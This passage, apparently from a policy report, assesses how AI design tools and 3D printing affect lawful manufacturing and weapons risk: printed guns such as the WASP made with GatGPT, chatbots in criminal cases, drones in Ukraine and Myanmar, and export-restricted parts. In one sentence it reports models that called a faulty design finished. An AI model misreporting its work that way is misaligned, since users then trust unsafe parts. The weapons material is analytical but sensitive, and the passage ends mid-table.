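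| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own tool movements | 83.0% |
| The uncut block | 10.6% |
| The same open model, writing its own tool movements | 7.9% |

Almost all of MillBill's accuracy came from the conventional software. Without it, the open model's parts were, on average, further from the design than an uncut block. The two frontier models did far better, even with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on their programs. With feedback, they might well have caught up with MillBill.

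A score of 97.4% doesn't mean that 97.4% of the parts were usable, because a part may be scrap if the remaining surface includes the hole for a shaft. The simulation also left out the clamps that hold the block, and the bending, vibration and wear of the cutter.

A reasonable plan can also produce a bad part because each cut changes what is left for the next. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 50,000 simulated machining jobs. When they withheld information about what earlier cuts had removed, the model still chose the right operations in the right order, but its tool movements removed the material much less accurately.

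MillBill's language model runs on the user's own computers, which the paper presents as an advantage for firms that want to keep their designs private. This also means no outside company has a record of the requests. The model is free to download, but the experiment used four data-centre processors rather than a home set-up.

### A shape that looks right and a part that works

A working part has to fit the parts around it, bear its load, last, and do its job as those parts move. A part can look right without meeting these requirements. In *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model Grok 4.6 designed a door latch that let the door open and close, but the bolt came to rest against the edge of the hole in the metal plate instead of entering it, so the door never locked again. After receiving this result from the simulation, the model reshaped the bolt and the latch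 worked.

The study's benchmark, FunCADBench, contains 46 mechanisms, ranging from a wall hook to a music box. Each model receives a request in plain language and designs the parts. A simulation then tests whether the mechanism does its complete job. A clamp, for instance, must close, hold an object and release it. A separate check detects parts that pass through each other. Models had one attempt of up to three hours at each task, and could test and revise their designs during that time.

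| Complexity | Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

All four models solved the wall hook and a small swing gate, and none solved the coin sorter or the music box. They did worst on tasks that depend on contact between parts, such as engaging, sliding, locking and releasing. Fable 5.2 has since replaced the best of these models, so the table probably understates what is possible in December.

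Good test reports mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra solved one task with only the written requirements, eight with a simulator as well, and 22 with organised tests and detailed reports of each failure. Grok solved 24 tasks with eight separate attempts at each, and 36 when each attempt could draw on the records of earlier ones. Hobbyists benefit in the same way when they report faults in one another's designs.

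Some mistakes occur in assemblies that can't occur in single parts. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) reports that language models often attach parts in ways that make no mechanical sense, such as fixing a bolt to the teeth of a gear, or list a hole that the program failed to cut. It gives each connection point a type so that the software rejects mismatches before building anything.

Engineers check strength with finite element analysis, which divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under a load. Singh's team ran it on the designs in *CADEngBench* and compared the results with those for a reference part. The best model's designs agreed with the reference in only 46.3% of the comparisons. The software almost always gave an answer, so a beginner could easily take a completed calculation as proof that a part was safe. The tests covered single parts under simple loads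 and left out buckling, heat and contact with other parts.

Such a calculation also assumes that the material is as strong as it should be. The first test batch that Pak and colleagues describe had less than a sixth of the stiffness that the powder's manufacturer advertised, which the design file would not have shown.

| Requirement | What AI tools now handle | What simulation can check | What still needs a physical trial |
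|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Setting dimensions, and correcting them after measurement | Overlaps, and dimensions outside tolerance | Whether the part came out the right size, and whether it slides or jams |
| Strength | Suggesting changes of shape, and tuning a printer from test results | Stress and bending in an ideal part under a known load | Weak layers, hidden defects and unexpected loads |
| Wear | Advice on suitable materials | Very little in these benchmarks, which repeat a motion only a few times | Long use |
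| Behaviour in an assembly | Most simple mechanisms and many of medium complexity | Sequences of movement, with approximate friction | Real friction, misalignment and variation between parts |

Zhang and colleagues printed some of their models' designs, including a mechanical counter, a timer and a device for reaching a cup at the back of a shelf. The prototypes show that at least some of the designs work in plastic as well as in simulation, but not how many would, because the researchers chose which ones to print.

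For harmless objects, a cheap printer can supply much of the missing evidence. Someone designing a drawer latch can print it, see that it sticks, describe the problem to a chatbot and print the revised version the same evening. AI and a printer are more useful together than alone, because the AI helps correct the design after a failed trial and the printer makes the next trial quick and inexpensive. The advantage shrinks when a trial is dangerous or when a defect appears only after long use.

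### What lawful users gain

Most people who use these tools want ordinary things, such as the replacement parts and custom fixtures that Du and colleagues mention. How much harm a restriction would do depends on how much these users would lose. A household could, for example, copy a broken dishwasher clip that the manufacturer no longer sells instead of replacing the whole machine. Owners of older equipment have the most to gain, since they often have the broken part but no drawing of it.

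Small manufacturers lack specialists more often than they lack machines. Planning a CNC job still depends on human experts, according to *MillBill*, and a workshop with three employees may not have one to spare. Eslaminia and colleagues similarly note that printing has spread to classrooms, laboratories and small firms whose users may have no training in manufacturing. A warning before a bad print saves these users material and machine time.

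Printing is also useful in medicine because each item can be made to fit one patient. AI help could let a clinic adapt a splint without hiring a designer, but the clinic would still need evidence that the splint is strong enough and safe against the skin.

These benefits are harder to measure than benchmark scores, and none of the studies counted repairs completed or money saved. They depend on the same general abilities as any other design work. A model that refused to help with hinges, springs or latches would be unable to help someone mend a cupboard, so how much a restriction hinders ordinary work depends heavily on how precisely it can single out the parts that cause concern.

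## Has AI help been used to make weapons?

In October 2026 Cody Wilson, who released the Liberator in 2013, presented a printed pistol called the WASP as the first AI-made gun. The crude single-shot weapon fired, so AI has helped to make at least one working gun. But Wilson's organisation had been working on printed guns for 13 years, so the WASP is weak evidence about what a beginner could do. The criminal cases that have drawn most attention to chatbots mainly involve people who discussed or planned violence with them, not people who made weapons.

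### The first "AI-made" gun

Wilson says he created the WASP with GatGPT, a chatbot that his organisation, Defense Distributed, built to answer questions about guns. By his account, he needed only ordinary conversation, so anyone else could do the same. In an interview with the technology site The Verge, he argued that his team had made "not an AI-generated gun, but an AI that can generate guns". Landymore (2026) relays these claims from the interview in *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds*.

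One pistol is good evidence that AI can help design a gun, but much weaker evidence that the same software would work for a stranger, which is the claim Wilson cares about.

A reporter from The Verge watched Wilson test the gun in Austin, Texas. *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026), from the Russian outlet Life.ru, describes three attempts with live ammunition. The pistol misfired on the first. After Wilson checked it, it fired on the second and third, though the last shot went above the target. Three attempts are too few to estimate the gun's reliability with any precision (a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9% to 99%) or to find out whether it breaks after a handful of rounds, as the Liberator did.

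Life.ru's account also makes the design work sound less automatic than Wilson's does. It reports that his team asked GatGPT for a new design based on an existing gun, and that the system helped work out the details after a person had approved the concept. People chose the starting point, judged the proposal and dealt with the misfire, so "AI-assisted" would describe the WASP better than "AI-made". The division of labour resembles the one behind General Motors' seat-belt bracket.

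The Verge also interviewed a firearms historian, who was unimpressed. The AI seemed to have started a trigger guard and not finished it, "leaving the trigger exposed, for no apparent reason", as quoted in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'* (Hawking, 2026). The grip also appears to be inverted.

The unfinished trigger guard matters more than the odd grip because a guard helps prevent accidental firing, and its absence endangers whoever handles the gun. Anyone familiar with firearms would notice the omission, but a beginner might assume it was intentional. Rodrigues and colleagues found the same kind of problem in harmless parts, where models sometimes reported a faulty design as finished.

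The WASP isn't much of an advance, either. The Verge thought it closely resembled the Liberator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*. Wilson designed the Liberator without a chatbot, and other designers have since released far more capable guns for free.

### Three years from chatbot to pistol

Defense Distributed launched GatGPT in September 2023, though most of the coverage in October 2026 treated it as new. OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023), an incident monitor entry dated 19 September, recorded the launch and noted that no harm had yet resulted. The Weekly Reload Podcast's *A New AI Promises to Help You Build a Gun* (2023), published on 25 September, said the chatbot had entered beta testing that week.

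The podcast's host tried an early version and found it had some of the same accuracy problems as the major chatbots. Wilson hoped to improve it with testers and data from online gun communities. He also wanted to build a commercial alternative to the large technology companies in search and advertising, and thought their reluctance to discuss guns gave him an opening.

Better language models, more data and more work by Wilson's team could each help explain why the WASP took another three years. The gun is more worrying if better models mattered most, because other people might soon manage something similar with a general-purpose model. Few others could repeat the result if it depended mainly on the team's experience and its own large library of gun files.

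### What Wilson and Everytown make of it

Wilson regards access to guns as a fundamental human right. He predicts that new printed designs could appear much faster as users constantly exchange ideas with AI. Justin Wagner, who leads law and policy work at the gun-control group Everytown, told The Verge that Wilson wants anyone to be able to design and make weapons, regardless of background checks or legal eligibility, "and that's dangerous".

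Both men describe GatGPT as making it easier to own a gun, though they disagree about whether that would be good. Both also have reasons to take it seriously, since Wilson wants users and publicity and Everytown wants companies and lawmakers to act. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the software can do what Wilson says.

Wilson's prediction about speed is plausible, since detailed reports of failures help both volunteer designers and AI models. But so many free designs are already online that most beginners aren't held back by a shortage of them. Faster design would first help skilled designers. Beginners would benefit later if those designers used the extra speed to produce guns that were easier to make, as the designer of the FGC-9 did without AI.

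Landymore writes that GatGPT could greatly increase the spread of untraceable guns if it works as advertised, and notes that the WASP has no serial number. This makes the WASP harder to trace, but the same is true of most privately made guns and has nothing to do with AI.

### Possibility and uplift

The WASP shows that a language model can contribute to a gun that fires, but not whether it provides uplift. GatGPT mainly addressed design, one of the seven barriers to making an object. Defense Distributed already had the equipment, the practical skill and people who could test a gun. It also had no need to avoid detection, and invited a reporter.

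A study from Middlebury describes a case in Santa Rosa where teenagers made guns with consumer 3D printers and downloaded files, without an AI system. GatGPT would provide uplift only if it helped beginners do better than they already do with free files. Wilson's demonstration did not include any beginners, so it did not test this.

Organisers also choose what a demonstration shows. A company that tried 20 designs and displayed only the one that fired would look the same as a company whose first design worked.

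However, the WASP's crude appearance is a poor guide to future designs, because general-purpose models have been improving quickly at design. GatGPT was built by an organisation that objects to large developers' rules against helping with guns, so people who want such help may not have to get it from those developers. The WASP should therefore raise estimates of the chance that AI will eventually help untrained people make guns, but it doesn't show that AI has already done so.

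### What chatbots contributed in criminal cases

Chatbots now come up in many investigations, but "help" can mean very different things. A chatbot may supply general information that a search engine would also have found, create or change a design, or troubleshoot by working out why someone's attempt failed. Sometimes it contributes nothing that mattered, because the person already had what they needed. Only help with design or troubleshooting clearly goes beyond a good search engine, and troubleshooting is probably the more valuable of the two for someone who already has a free design file.

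On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots and gun violence. They asked the companies to block, among other things, advice on building untraceable guns, and warned that chatbots could provide information on making guns with 3D printers. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the letters gave three examples of AI-linked gun violence: a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas. The prosecutors used them to argue that chatbots can validate harmful impulses, a serious concern but a separate one from weapon-making. They had good reason to cite a clear case of a chatbot helping someone make a gun if they knew of one, so the lack of such an example is mild evidence that these cases are rare or hard to document.

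Everytown uses a similarly broad category. Its September 2026 white paper examines incidents of "chatbot-assisted gun violence", according to a summary quoted in *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots* (Knighton, 2026). One of its cases is a shooting at Florida State University (News Radio 610, *AI Report*, 2026). Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI over allegations of harm to children and the use of ChatGPT in self-harm and school shootings (Novak, *Florida Man Wants OpenAI to Stop New Models*, 2026). A chatbot could have played an important part in any of these events without helping to make the weapon.

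ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists attacks in which AI provided information or help with planning, including the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a stabbing at a Finnish school that May. The 16-year-old Finnish attacker spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. The Canadian shooting that the prosecutors mention took place in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance".

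| Case | Reported contribution of AI | Relevance to making a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The WASP, Texas, 2026 | Design, under the direction of an experienced team | Direct |
| Cybertruck explosion, Las Vegas, 2025 | General information or planning | Limited; the attack did not depend on a fabricated part |
| School stabbing, Finland, 2025 | Work on a manifesto and an attack plan | None; the attacker used a blade |
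| Mass shooting, Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Information and guidance, according to a lawsuit | The allegation concerns carrying out the attack |
| Suicides in Florida and Texas | Validation of suicidal thoughts, according to prosecutors | None |

None of these criminal cases is evidence that a chatbot helped someone make a printed gun, a drone or a weapon part, and none is a clear example of a chatbot helping with troubleshooting. Even in the test of the WASP, Wilson checked the gun himself after it misfired. But investigators rarely publish a suspect's whole chat history, so these few known cases can't establish that nobody has received this kind of help.

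### Why the record may miss cases

A case enters the public record as AI-assisted only when someone connects the weapon to the AI conversation that helped its maker. The AI's developer can see the conversation but usually not what the user makes afterwards, and police who find a gun may never see the conversation.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how late AI misuse can become public. OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's account for use linked to potential violence, and the company banned it without telling the police, according to *Killer Apps*, a report from CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate. Months later, the user allegedly killed eight people. Without the attack, the public would probably never have heard of the ban. Someone who makes a gun with a chatbot's help and never uses it attracts even less attention.

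Companies have no settled duty to report such users. The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when someone indicates a plan to harm others. Fortune (2026) discusses whether the law should require such reports, by analogy with a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling. After a patient killed a woman whom nobody had warned, the court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person from serious danger. Most American states now recognise some version of this duty. Even if courts extended it to AI companies, it might not cover a user who asks for help with a gun part and never mentions a victim.

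Criminal charges rarely require prosecutors to show how a defendant learned to make a gun. The Department of Justice's *Man Arrested and Charged with Attempting to Provide Al-Qaida with Weapons* describes a Tulsa, Oklahoma, man who allegedly tried to supply 3D-printed weapons to someone he thought was collecting them for al-Qaida. He was charged with attempting to support a terrorist organisation and with illegally possessing or transferring a machine gun. Prosecutors could prove both charges without establishing whether he had learned from a forum, a video or a chatbot.

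Investigations also tend to begin with physical objects. In southern Illinois, police raided a man's home after New York customs officers stopped a parcel on its way to him. According to prosecutors, it held two silencers. Parker's *Southern Illinois man who printed unregistered 3D guns sentenced to 8 years* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to eight years for printing unregistered guns. In December 2026, a Baltimore man was convicted over more than a dozen printed guns, according to CBS News' *Baltimore man convicted on weapons charges* (2026). Once police have found the guns, they have less need to search through months of chats.

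AI developers publish threat reports describing accounts they have banned for misuse, which can include attempts that never reach a court. But each company sees only its own service, chooses which cases to publish, and seldom learns whether the user finished anything. A ban for asking about a gun part is evidence that somebody wanted help, but it doesn't show whether the help worked. No company can report on how people use a model on their own computers, and Defense Distributed has little incentive to publicise misuse of GatGPT.

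Such reports can also obscure the relevant cases by grouping them under broad labels. The prosecutors note that OpenAI's rules prohibit using ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use" but don't specifically mention firearms. If a company reported only the total number of violations of that rule, the figure would include people who wanted to buy or fire a gun as well as people who wanted to make one.

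### Why the record may exaggerate AI's role

As more people use chatbots, more suspects will have used them, whether or not chatbots helped them make weapons. If 60% of people of a suspect's age regularly used a chatbot, police would expect to find one on about 60% of suspects' phones even if chatbots contributed nothing to weapon-making. A rise in cases that mention AI could therefore reflect the growing popularity of chatbots rather than a growing effect on crime.

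News coverage can overstate the connection between AI help and weapon-making. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) reports on a police raid on a "doomsday prepper" that forced the evacuation of 80 properties. Even if the man used ChatGPT, whether it was to blame would depend on what he asked, what the chatbot told him, and whether he could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

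Lawsuits have a similar bias. A family suing an AI company needs to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, while the company wants to show that the chatbot only repeated public information. Until a court has examined the full conversation, readers can't tell from an allegation of "assistance" whether the user received a design, a general fact or encouragement.

Researchers from CCDH and CNN posed as teenagers planning attacks and asked ten chatbots about places to target and weapons to use. The results are evidence of how the chatbots answer such questions. Nobody in the test tried to make a weapon, so it isn't a case of AI help being used to make one, and the results don't measure how much the answers would have helped.

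The number of conversations flagged as suspicious would be a poor measure of how many people were making weapons with AI, because it would include many lawful users. Everytown wants human reviewers to examine chats that combine firearms with signs of violence or self-harm. Knighton, who writes for a gun-rights site, agrees the concern is legitimate but objects that self-defence is also violence. A gun owner who asks about protecting a home might trigger a review without intending any crime. Such reviews could still prevent deaths.

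The undercount and the overcount affect different kinds of cases, so they don't cancel out. Even a trivial use of AI may make the news after a public attack, because such attacks are intensely scrutinized, while important help with a quiet attempt to make a gun may go unnoticed. The most informative evidence would be a case in which police recovered a failed part, the chatbot conversation about what was wrong with it, and a later version that worked. Investigators could then ask whether the suspect would have found the fault without the chatbot. The answer might matter for someone like the middle-school pupil in North Carolina who, according to Middlebury, brought in a printed gun that did not work.

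## How do drones and export-restricted parts differ from firearms?

Because gun designs are free and printers are cheap, the main barriers to making a firearm are now the skill to finish and test it and, sometimes, the supply of ammunition. For armed drones, a printer makes only the easy part. Builders still have to buy the electronics, and an opponent can jam the finished aircraft. Parts for missiles and nuclear equipment, which companies generally need a government licence to export, are even harder to make. They require industrial machines, special materials, thorough testing and experienced staff, none of which a hobbyist's printer provides.

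Many gun laws regulate a component that a printer can make, so printing helps people get around them. Printing is less useful for getting around the trade restrictions that have hurt drone builders in Myanmar, because those cover components that a hobbyist can't print.

### Printed parts in Ukraine

Ukraine has the best-documented use of printing in drone warfare. *Additive Manufacturing in the Military Technology Sector* (Suckau, 2025) reports that the Druk Army, a network of volunteers with printers, delivered 11 million printed items, weighing about 277 tonnes in total, to the front in 2024. The average item weighed roughly 25 grams, so most were probably small parts and accessories, not drone bodies.

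Some volunteers who began as hobbyists now run much larger operations. Yurii Sakhno used to print puzzles on a simple machine at home. He now runs 47 printers that can turn about 600 kilograms of plastic a month into components for the army, according to *Сорок сім принтерів для фронту* (2026), an article in a Ukrainian computing magazine. The Druk Army's reported output is almost 40 times that amount. Volunteers were still making weapons this way in July 2026, when PBS NewsHour broadcast *How volunteers with 3D printers make weapons for Ukraine* (Ostrovsky and Patin, 2026).

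The state's own supply is growing quickly. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October 2026 that drone deliveries had reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The headline overstates the increase, which is about 270%, and the figure measures deliveries, not production. Suckau describes volunteers and companies as parts of one supply network, which began as a response to shortages and became more professional. Nobody has published systematic data on how much the printed parts contribute to the fighting.

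Sources also differ on how much of a drone people print. UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* (2025), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Ukrainian forces with pioneering printed drones. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, writing for the same institute, say that printing can produce entire drones but that nobody yet uses it for entire weapon systems. The two statements are compatible if an "entire" printed drone means a complete body. A person who prints the frame of an armed drone still has to find motors, power, electronics, a radio link, explosives and somebody who can fly it.

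Quality matters less for drones than for most aircraft because nobody is on board and the army loses only a cheap aircraft if a frame cracks. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen note that the US Department of Defense has relaxed its requirements for printed drone components and that war makes people more willing to accept the drawbacks of printing.

### Armed groups in Myanmar

Myanmar better shows what printing does for people without a state's resources. After the military seized power in February 2021, new armed groups formed with few guns and no aircraft. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes how they adapted Chinese agricultural and consumer drones, bought online and brought across the border from China or Thailand. Printing helped them reassemble the drones locally.

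Armed groups in Myanmar later built some of their own drones. One printed model, the Liberator, shares only its name with Cody Wilson's pistol. Its designers modelled it on a Ukrainian drone, according to The Diplomat (2025), which also reports that foreign experts helped the groups develop drones and that Myanmar's diaspora helped pay for the work. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial components, open knowledge, networks for sharing it, and improvised production. Printing is a form of improvised production, so it is one of several contributors.

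The resistance used drones with considerable success. *The war from the sky* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflict, counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups at over 600 locations since December 2021. The true number of strikes is higher, because ACLED combines strikes on the same place on the same day into one event and counts strikes during a battle as part of the battle.

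By July 2025 the groups were losing their advantage, as DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) also reported. ACLED attributes this mainly to restrictions on supplies, not to frames. In September 2024 the military asked China to block exports of drone parts and other goods with both civilian and military uses. It also reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold or imported such goods in Myanmar. The groups increasingly struggled to get all the parts they needed. The price of an agricultural drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250, though inflation and a weaker currency contributed.

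Jamming also limited the use of drones, and a 3D printer would not have solved either that problem or the shortage of parts. One small group in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to the military's jammers, while better-funded groups could still cope. ACLED relied partly on 17 interviews, so it can't separate the effect of jamming from that of the parts shortage.

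The military's leader, meanwhile, visited Chinese drone manufacturers in November 2023 and reportedly ordered thousands of parts, and China and Russia later provided training. The military also copied the resistance's improvised designs. Cheap, easily copied designs helped the rebels first, but an opponent with more money and better suppliers could use them too.

### Jihadist plots and propaganda

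Jihadists interested in 3D printing seem to focus on drones more than other extremists do. In October 2025 Belgian police arrested three young people in Antwerp who allegedly planned to attack politicians with a drone carrying explosives. Police found a 3D printer at one suspect's home, and the authorities said the group had probably meant to make drone components with it. *3D-Printed Warfare* (Elkind, 2026) treats the case as a sign of growing interest. However, a home printer is weak evidence now that millions of people own one.

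Mohammad Al-Bared, a student in Birmingham, used a 3D printer to build a drone that he intended for the Islamic State, and a British court jailed him. Elkind also describes a manual that a pro-Islamic State outlet published in March 2025, which covered printed accessories for drones. According to a July 2024 United Nations report, Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, was experimenting with printing weapons and components for adapting commercial drones.

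Elkind considers printing a supplementary or experimental capability for these groups. Their propaganda still mostly recommends knives, vehicles and arson, which need no technical knowledge and are unlikely to arouse suspicion. The appeal of these simple methods probably explains the small number of cases better than any difficulty with printers does.

UNIDIR's commentary concludes that the main common enabler of improvised weapons is knowledge rather than hardware. The groups that have made the most progress invested in people. Al-Shabaab hired skilled staff to experiment with printing, some members of Latin American cartels travelled to Ukraine to learn about drones, and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen acquired its drone capability from the Houthis despite their opposing ideologies. The commentary doesn't assess whether a chatbot could replace such teachers. If one could, AI might help a would-be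 drone builder more than a better printer would.

### Why restricted parts are harder to make

An industrial metal printer is very different from a hobbyist's desktop printer. Suckau puts the price of entry-level printers at about €200 and says industrial ones can cost more than €100,000. Only some industrial techniques worry arms-control specialists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, cites research that classes nine of 33 printing techniques as potentially high risk.

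Materials are a separate obstacle. Engineers know much less about how printed metal behaves than about cast metal, which people have been making for thousands of years. Printed metal is built in layers, so its strength can vary with direction. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a country with a secret programme which prints parts to avoid suspicious purchases may have to buy restricted powders instead, and that those orders would also alert other governments.

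A part's strength is hard to check because the most thorough test breaks the part. The manufacturer then has to trust that the next part made from the same file is equally strong. That is a reasonable assumption for an established process but a riskier one for printing, whose quality varies. Suckau says it currently takes about five years to qualify a critical aerospace component, meaning to show that it is reliable enough to use. The failure of one such part can disable or destroy the whole system, so a maker can't accept the losses that an army accepts with cheap drones.

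The fourth requirement is experienced people. According to an October 2018 workshop brief from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, printing needs skilled engineers and technicians to create designs, prepare the instructions and run the machines. One participant thought developing a single new metal part could take several years of research.

Many printed military parts are only ever made as demonstrations. The shipbuilder Damen printed a ship's propeller in the late 2010s but never put it into series production because of high costs and regulatory burdens. The often-repeated claim that the defence company Raytheon could print 80% of a missile is also about what is possible. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen found that most of what is printed for missiles is individual parts and components.

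The theft of uranium enrichment plans from Urenco, a European consortium, also gives reason to doubt that a design file is enough. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan stole the plans, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that the plans often slowed their recipients down because they were incomplete and didn't explain the original engineers' choices. Pakistan needed about six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed their own equipment, though some of the gap is because those countries chose simpler designs. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. North Korea did better because it soon manufactured the equipment itself, which suggests that leaked designs are most useful to countries that already have capable industries.

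### The Middlebury warning

The well-known report *WMD Capabilities Enabled by Additive Manufacturing* (Daase, Christopher and colleagues, 2019) warned that new technology might remove this need for expertise. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction. People often call it the Middlebury report because three of its five authors worked at the Middlebury Institute in California. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the research, which drew on technical papers, patents and interviews with American and European experts.

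A government that wants nuclear weapons in secret has historically needed specialist engineers and foreign suppliers, and export controls work by watching the suppliers. AI-based generative design might do some of the engineers' work, and industrial printers might make some of what the suppliers sold. The government would then need to recruit fewer people and make fewer purchases that others could notice. The authors described three dangers to Scientific American: a country with an existing missile programme could produce or test missiles faster, a new weapons programme could build its infrastructure without alerting inspectors, and the technologies could lead to a kind of weapon nobody had foreseen.

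The report's claims were more cautious than some of the publicity. The Middlebury Institute said that the threats were not imminent and quoted the report's description of some risks as "less likely or even speculative". The forecast runs to 2030, according to the abstract on Domestic Preparedness, an emergency-management site, so about four years of it remain.

The evidence so far supports this caution. Suckau wrote in October 2025 that the worst predictions about printing, including printed weapons of mass destruction, had not come true. In May 2026 Grand-Clément and Reinertsen found that militaries mainly print parts and components. The main constraints they identified were variable quality, difficulties with certification, a shortage of skilled people, legal disputes over designs, and poor suitability for mass production. Even before the Middlebury report appeared, the Stanley Center's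 brief had described the risk of nuclear proliferation from printing as low.

But these findings only partly test the warning. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen interviewed 13 experts and studied conventional weapons, mostly held by lawful militaries. They also point out that public information shows what printing can make but gives little indication of how often anyone uses it. A secret nuclear programme would not appear in such a survey. Montgomery's statement that there is no evidence of increased risk is an even weaker test, because it relies on a 2017 study that predates the warning.

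Russia evaded sanctions to obtain industrial printers for drone engines, which made the engines cheaper, according to NV's *Russia circumvents sanctions to 3D-print jet drone turbines* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Economist. This is the closest thing to a confirmation, but Russia already had an established arms industry. The case resembles the first danger on the Middlebury list, although it involves drones instead of missiles. It also shows that printing doesn't free a country from foreign suppliers, since Russia had to get the machines from abroad. It is evidence about printers, not about AI taking over designers' work.

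### Which limits could AI ease?

Some constraints on lawful manufacturers hardly matter to anyone else. A secret programme can ignore intellectual property and doesn't need a certificate, but it still has to deal with the problem that makes certification necessary, which is that two parts made from the same file may not be equally strong.

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen expect AI to help at every stage of printing. It could propose designs and simulate how a part would perform before printing. It could also monitor the machine and compare the part with a detailed digital model, which might reveal defects that inspectors would otherwise miss. If this works, AI would make quality more consistent and certification quicker. However, their primer gives no measurements of how much AI has helped, and Suckau says researchers are still investigating machine learning for quality monitoring.

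Language models could reduce the need for skilled designers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that they may let people modify design files and make components without leaving traces for regulators. But a chatbot's advice is less of a substitute for the practice machinists need to adjust the process and finish the part. Montgomery adds that complex equipment requires a good deal of tacit knowledge, which a file doesn't transfer.

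None of these assessments suggests that AI can supply a restricted material or an industrial machine. Monitoring software is of little use without a good machine and sensors, so organisations that already have this equipment would benefit most. The system that Pak and colleagues tested, for instance, needed a laboratory testing machine.

Montgomery points out that AI could speed up the development of enrichment equipment but could also help analysts find the sites where a country makes it. Early results are uneven. In one trial, a system that searched news articles for signs of nuclear proliferation missed known cases.

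### What a state, an armed group and a lone person can do

How much printing and AI add depends on what somebody already has.

| | Armed drones | Parts for missiles or nuclear equipment |
|---|---|---|
| State | Can buy or make them in large numbers; printing adds spare parts and quick changes to designs | Can pay for industrial machines, specialists and years of testing, though sanctions and detection remain obstacles |
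| Organised armed group | Can adapt commercial drones and print some parts, but depends on imported components and is vulnerable to jamming | Rarely has the industrial base; the printing on record covers guns, munitions and drone parts |
| Lone person | Can buy a finished consumer drone, so a printed frame adds little | Lacks the machines, materials, testing and staff |

States have the most to gain from printing restricted parts because they can meet the other requirements for making a weapon. Montgomery expects the technology to improve the arsenals of advanced nuclear powers more than it helps other countries acquire nuclear weapons. This risk is serious, but it differs from the popular fear that anyone with a printer could make such weapons.

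Armed groups gain most with drones because they can divide the work among specialists, learn from each failure and find replacements for parts they can't import. A group that loses its suppliers may still be unable to continue, as many in Myanmar found. AI advice might help such a group choose substitutes or train new members, but no published assessment has measured this.

For a person working alone, printing makes the biggest difference with guns, because a gun is the only one of these objects for which a cheap machine can make a part that the law tries to keep from people. Scientific American speculated that a printer might also have helped David Hahn, an American boy scout who tried to build a nuclear reactor in his backyard in the mid-1990s, finish before the authorities intervened. It gave no evidence that he was delayed by the lack of a part a printer could have made.

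## Do manufacturing services and cloud labs make misuse easier or easier to stop?

Manufacturing services and cloud labs let customers use machines they couldn't afford or operate themselves, which could help someone trying to make a weapon. But the customer has to go through a company that can ask questions, keep a record and refuse the job, unlike someone using a printer at home. How much harder this makes misuse depends on whether companies check who is ordering and why, which the law in many places doesn't require.

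### How an order passes through

Someone who orders a shelf bracket from a manufacturing service uploads a design file, chooses a material and quantity, and gives payment details and a delivery address. Software or an employee works out whether the company's machines can make the part and what it will cost. The company then makes the bracket or passes the job to a subcontractor, inspects the result and ships it. It can check the customer at the start, the file before accepting the job, and the destination before shipping, when export rules may also apply. The part's purpose is harder to check, because a shelf bracket may look much like one for a military vehicle.

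Grand-Clément and Reinertsen advise manufacturers to vet subcontractors and apply know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and whether the order makes sense for them. In a long supply chain, there may be no single firm that knows who has the file and who is making what. They also suggest certified workshops with controlled access to files, and a log of what each firm transferred, when, and how sensitive it was. They don't measure how many services already take these steps.

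*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) divides a cloud lab order into three steps. First, the customer opens an account with personal details, payment information and a commercial or academic affiliation, then specifies the experiment in the lab's software. The customer may send in samples or use the lab's own materials. Second, robots run the experiment while the customer follows the data in almost real time and can often change the instructions. Third, the customer receives a report and sometimes a physical product. The lab can check the customer and the plan before the robots start, but it also has to review any later changes.

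| | Home printer | Manufacturing service | Cloud lab |
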